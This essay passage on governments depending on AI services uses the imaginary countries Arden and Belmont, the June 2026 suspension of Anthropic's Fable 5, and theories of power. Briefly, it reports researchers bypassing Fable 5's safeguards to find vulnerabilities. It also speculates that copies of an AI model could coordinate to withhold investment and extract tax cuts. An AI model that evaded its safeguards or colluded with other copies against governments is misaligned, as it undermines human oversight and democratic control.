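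Hirschman criticised his own theory about three decades after the book, in *Beyond asymmetry*. He argued that the stronger country has many other concerns, while the weaker one thinks about the relationship constantly and may work harder to escape it. The same could be true of a government that depends on an AI system, but only if its ministers notice the dependence, which they have little reason to do while the service is reliable.

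### How the two kinds differ

| | Dependence on investors | Dependence on a service |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the loss | Owners expect to keep less of their profit | The service stops, for any reason |
| Who decides | Many owners, each about their own project | Whoever can stop the service, or nobody if it breaks down |
| Which policies carry a penalty | Those that lower returns, such as a higher profit tax | Those that require stopping or replacing the service |
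| What remedy works | Lower or better designed taxes, limits on moving money abroad, public investment | A second supplier, trained staff, reserves |

A government that mistook dependence on a service for dependence on investors, or the reverse, would pay for a remedy that did not work. A tax cut can persuade investors to revive a cancelled factory, but it cannot restore a service that has broken down. Training staff to run the tax office by hand would not help against a capital strike.

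The timing differs as well. Cancelled projects reduce output over several years, whereas a service can stop in an afternoon.

### Arden and Belmont

Arden and Belmont are imaginary countries of the same size. AI systems in each country collect 100 billion a year in taxes and run the power supply.

Private companies own the systems in Arden, and several competitors could take over any system within a month. But none of these companies will build new power stations or computing capacity for a return of less than 5 percent after tax. As in the earlier examples, they will build at a 50 percent profit tax but not at 60 percent.

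Belmont relies on a single AI system that nobody owns. The government lets the system keep what it needs for repairs and expansion, and can tax away the rest. The system sends out tax bills and supplies electricity in the same way under every policy. But nobody knows how to alter it without shutting it down, and the last human tax inspectors retired years ago.

Building a replacement would take Belmont five years. Suppose that new staff could collect 40 billion in the first year after a shutdown and 12 billion more each year after that, reaching 100 billion in the sixth. The country would lose 180 billion over the first five years (60, 48, 36, 24 and 12 billion), not counting any power cuts.

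Suppose both parliaments discover that their systems audit small shops far more often than rich households. Arden can switch to a competitor next month, but Belmont has to put up with the audits unless it thinks ending them is worth 180 billion. If both parliaments instead want to raise the profit tax to 60 percent, Arden has to consider the power stations it would lose, while Belmont can simply pass the law.

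In depending on its power supply, Belmont is no worse off than a city that cannot do without its only bridge. Being unable to replace the tax system takes more away from voters, because that system makes thousands of decisions they might want to change, such as whom to audit.

An owner would make Belmont's position worse. The owner could threaten to shut the system down unless Belmont paid 20 billion a year. The threat would not be entirely credible, since a shutdown would also end the owner's income, but with 180 billion at stake, some governments would pay. Because the system has no owner, nobody profits from the five-year delay, and Belmont avoids this bargaining.

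Emerson described four changes that can reduce an imbalance of power:

- The weaker side can learn to want less of what the other side supplies.
- It can find another source.
- It can give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship.
- It can deprive the stronger side of alternatives, for instance by forming a coalition, as workers do in a trade union.

Arden can try to reduce its dependence by using less electricity, building public power stations, offering companies contracts they could not get elsewhere, or agreeing on a minimum tax with neighbouring countries so that companies have nowhere cheaper to go. Belmont can tax its system freely because the system does not respond to anything the government could offer or take away. For the same reason, the government cannot bargain with it, and can only use less electricity or find another source.

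Keeping another source ready costs money long before anyone needs it. Suppose Belmont could keep a second system ready for 6 billion a year. The system would collect 80 billion in the first year after a shutdown and the full 100 billion each year after that, so a shutdown would cost 20 billion instead of 180 billion. The second system pays for itself if the yearly chance of a shutdown is above 6/160, or about 4 percent. After twenty years without a fault, a finance minister looking for savings might well decide that the chance was lower and cancel the system.

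Emerson also described a response he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Belmont's voters might come to see frequent audits as a normal part of running a shop and mind them less, but the country would be just as dependent.

### When Anthropic withdrew two models

No country relies on AI as heavily as Belmont does. But in June 2026 a government order abruptly stopped a widely used AI service, which gives some idea of how easily its users could replace it.

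On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model.

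The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department allowed some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and both models were back the next day.

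*Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an article on the technology site ServeTheHome, describes a software project that stopped as soon as access ended because the older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were much less accurate at the work. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British companies were testing and British hospitals were piloting (CXM, 2026).

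The strongest claim of damage came from Legion, an American company that makes tools for lawyers and employs software developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A company asking a court to suspend an order has good reason to describe the harm this way. Legion argued that its field was so competitive that it could never regain the ground it lost, but every competitor that used Fable 5 lost access to the model on the same day.

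Most customers had other models they could use. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said all its other models would stay available. The company also objected that the order achieved little, because several less capable models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, anyone who had used Fable 5 for that work could have switched to one of them.

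The withdrawal came only three days after the release, when hospitals were still running pilots and nobody had had time to dismiss the staff who could do the work without Fable 5. The episode therefore shows that a new model is fairly easy to replace, but it does not show the same for a model in long use. The Pentagon, which had used Anthropic's products since 2024, gave its staff 180 days to remove them.

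The Commerce Department made the decision that stopped the service, although neither the AI nor its supplier had sought to end it. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency formally reviewed the decision. Mayer Brown notes that the department had previously told companies that using software remotely over the internet did not count as an export. British hospitals lost access because the department changed its reading of American law, and British policy had not caused the loss and could not have reversed it.

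The order showed other governments that Washington could use such dependence as Hirschman feared, although it was not doing so here, since it demanded nothing from Britain. The British Parliament could tax Anthropic's British profits as it pleased and still have no influence over such a decision.

The order also showed how much the supplier depended on the government. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours. Before it got its models back, it trained an additional safeguard that blocks more harmless requests than before. It also promised to give officials early access to future models and significant computing capacity for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. Unlike a company that wants to sell its product, a system like Belmont's would have no reason to make such concessions.

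### How many suppliers there are

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each stage of AI production is. The measure, which Hirschman introduced in 1945, is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Ten equal suppliers score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

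| Stage | Score | Equal-sized suppliers that would give this score |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | about 9 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | about 7 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | just over 1 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

These scores suggest that a government that lost one model could choose from several others, as most of Fable 5's users could. But switching can be hard even when there are many suppliers. A tax office that had built all its records and procedures around one model for ten years might need years to move to any of the other eight.

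Suppliers in the same country may also become unavailable together. On the day the Commerce Department partly relaxed its order to Anthropic, another American developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A British hospital that subscribed to a second American model in case it lost the first would have had less protection than it expected.

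Akimitsu argues that the threat from the most concentrated stages is the loss of the input rather than a higher price, because each input makes up only a small part of the final cost. But if the only maker of chip-printing machines stopped selling them, existing data centres would keep running until their chips wore out. The loss would build up slowly, like the loss from a capital strike, so governments would have some time to respond, whereas they would have none if somebody switched off the model that ran their power supply.

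### Whether a constraint with nobody behind it is power

Ministers in Arden may drop a tax because they expect it to make companies invest less, while those in Belmont may drop a plan to replace the tax system because it would cost 180 billion. Political theorists disagree about whether power is involved when nobody has tried to influence the decision. The disagreement matters because people expect those who hold power to justify how they use it, but don't expect a justification for natural constraints such as the weather.

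*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats the most advanced AI systems as holders of power, proposing that they should count as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. It claims only that these systems make important decisions and limit the choices open to others, not that they are conscious or are persons. Belmont's system fits this description in its dealings with shopkeepers, since it decides whom to audit. Its relation to parliament is different, because it never decides anything in response to what parliament does.

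In *Capitalists Rule Ok?*, the political philosopher Barry (2002) argues that people who own or manage capital have power over government even when they take no visible action. He compares them with consumers, who most people accept have power over producers. Customers who stop buying a baker's bread do not meet, make threats or think about the baker's future, but the baker changes the recipe to win them back. Owners who stop building factories affect a government in the same way, through what Lindblom described as an automatic punishment. Anyone who says that owners lack power because they do not act together would have to say the same of consumers and voters.

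Customers influence the baker because what they buy depends on what the baker makes. If AI managers that maximised returns ran Arden's companies, the companies' investment would depend on the tax rate, so by the same reasoning the companies would have power over the government. Belmont's system would not have this power, because it does the same work whatever parliament decides.

The comparison less clearly applies to companies with no owners. Barry's later article *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003) describes a real conflict of interest between capitalists and governments, like that between consumers and producers. An unowned company that moves its money abroad may have no interest in the result, and the lower tax that follows need not benefit anyone. The government still has to adapt to the company, but that may not mean the company has power over it, just as crops that fail without enough water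 don't have power over the farmers who must adapt to them.

The political scientist Keith Dowding holds that some groups get what they want without trying, and that this is luck and not power. The luck is systematic if one can predict it from a group's position in society. For example, companies may get a tax cut because trade unions fail to organise against it. Dowding thinks it would be a mistake to blame the companies for a decision they did nothing to bring about. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003), he argues that these definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and are a better basis for empirical research.

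On this view, an AI-run firm whose taxes stay low because ministers fear losing investment is lucky at most. If low taxes do not help it achieve any goal, it is not even lucky. Belmont's system is not lucky either, because it gains nothing from being hard to replace. The rich households that it rarely audits are the lucky ones. This result is useful because it draws attention to the people who benefit and might resist a replacement.

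Barry replied that only an arbitrarily narrow definition of power could exclude capitalists. In *Power and luck*, Lukes and Haglund also question whether separating luck from power gives any new insight into power. If a minister drops a tax for fear of losing investment, calling the companies lucky rather than powerful does not change that decision.

Dowding's distinction matters for what could happen next. In *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, a later reply to commentators, he discusses how powerlessness depends on the difficulty of acting together. A capital strike is hard for thousands of human owners to organise, but it might be easier for thousands of copies of one AI model, since each copy could predict what the others would do. If the copies learned to withhold investment together to get a tax cut, they would no longer be merely lucky. But some might stop cooperating, as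 one model did in the vending-machine simulations.

In *Nobody to shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2008) debate cases in which people clearly face a social constraint but no powerful actor seems responsible for it. In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, for example, a tenant farmer whose house is about to be demolished wants to know whom he should shoot. The tractor driver has orders from the bank, the bank has orders from the East, and perhaps there is nobody to shoot. Hayward and Lukes agree that the study of power has to consider political as well as moral responsibility, but disagree about how to analyse such cases.

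Steven Lukes sharply distinguishes power, which involves somebody who is responsible, from structural constraint. In Belmont, this approach holds responsible the ministers who bought a system nobody could alter and didn't replace the last tax inspectors when they retired. The ministers could have acted differently, and voters can hold them to account. But the approach is harder to apply if the decisions were spread over thirty years and each was reasonable at the time. Shopkeepers would still face the same audits, but there may be nobody to blame for them.

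*On power and responsibility* (Hayward 2006) argues that Lukes's line leaves out many unequal constraints on people's freedom. Hayward would judge a power relation by whether the people it affects can help to reshape it. Belmont does badly by this standard because its voters cannot change the tax system for five years. Arden does better because its voters can replace the system, though they have little say over what return companies will accept.

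Hayward's approach risks making the concept of power too broad. Belmont's voters cannot move a mountain range either, and it would be odd to say that the mountains have power over them. She can answer that people built the tax system and could have built it differently. That answer works for Belmont today, but it would be weaker for a system that other AI systems had designed, with no human choice behind most of its features.

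Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, argues that neither of them fully shows how power works through structures and individuals together. Dowding (2008), in *Agency and structure*, argues instead that structural and individual descriptions can both be true, and that the choice between them reflects what the speaker wants to change. "The system ties parliament's hands" and "ministers failed to train a replacement" can describe the same facts about Belmont. The second would be more useful to an official who wants to prevent another Belmont, because it identifies something that somebody could do.

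Karl Marx would have been less surprised than most by an economy without human owners. *Capital* (1867) treats the capitalist as "capital personified", somebody who carries out a process that would go on without them. Capitalists buy labour and materials to make more money, and competitors who reinvest drive out those who don't, so a generous factory owner has to behave in much the same way as a greedy one. In the third volume, Marx observed that in companies with shareholders a hired manager already did the capitalist's work, while the owners only supplied the money.

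If the capitalist only carries out this process, an AI manager could too. A return maximiser that sends its money wherever it grows fastest would personify capital better than a human owner, who gets tired, gives money to charity and dies. Arden's government would then face the same constraint even after the last human owner was gone. Belmont's system would not personify capital, because it does not try to turn money into more money.

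Marx's theory of profit creates a problem for this extension. He held that profit comes from the unpaid labour of workers, and that machines pass on their own value to a product without adding new value. An economy in which machines did all the work would therefore produce no profit in his sense, and would contain no capital for an AI system to personify. The problem arises only once automation is nearly complete, because a single automated firm could still profit in competition with firms that employed people. Most economists today reject the labour theory of value and so avoid the problem, but they must also give up Marx's explanation of why money must always be used to make more money, and rely instead on competition between firms. The earlier calculations suggest that at moderate tax rates this competition would take decades to push out firms that did not maximise returns.
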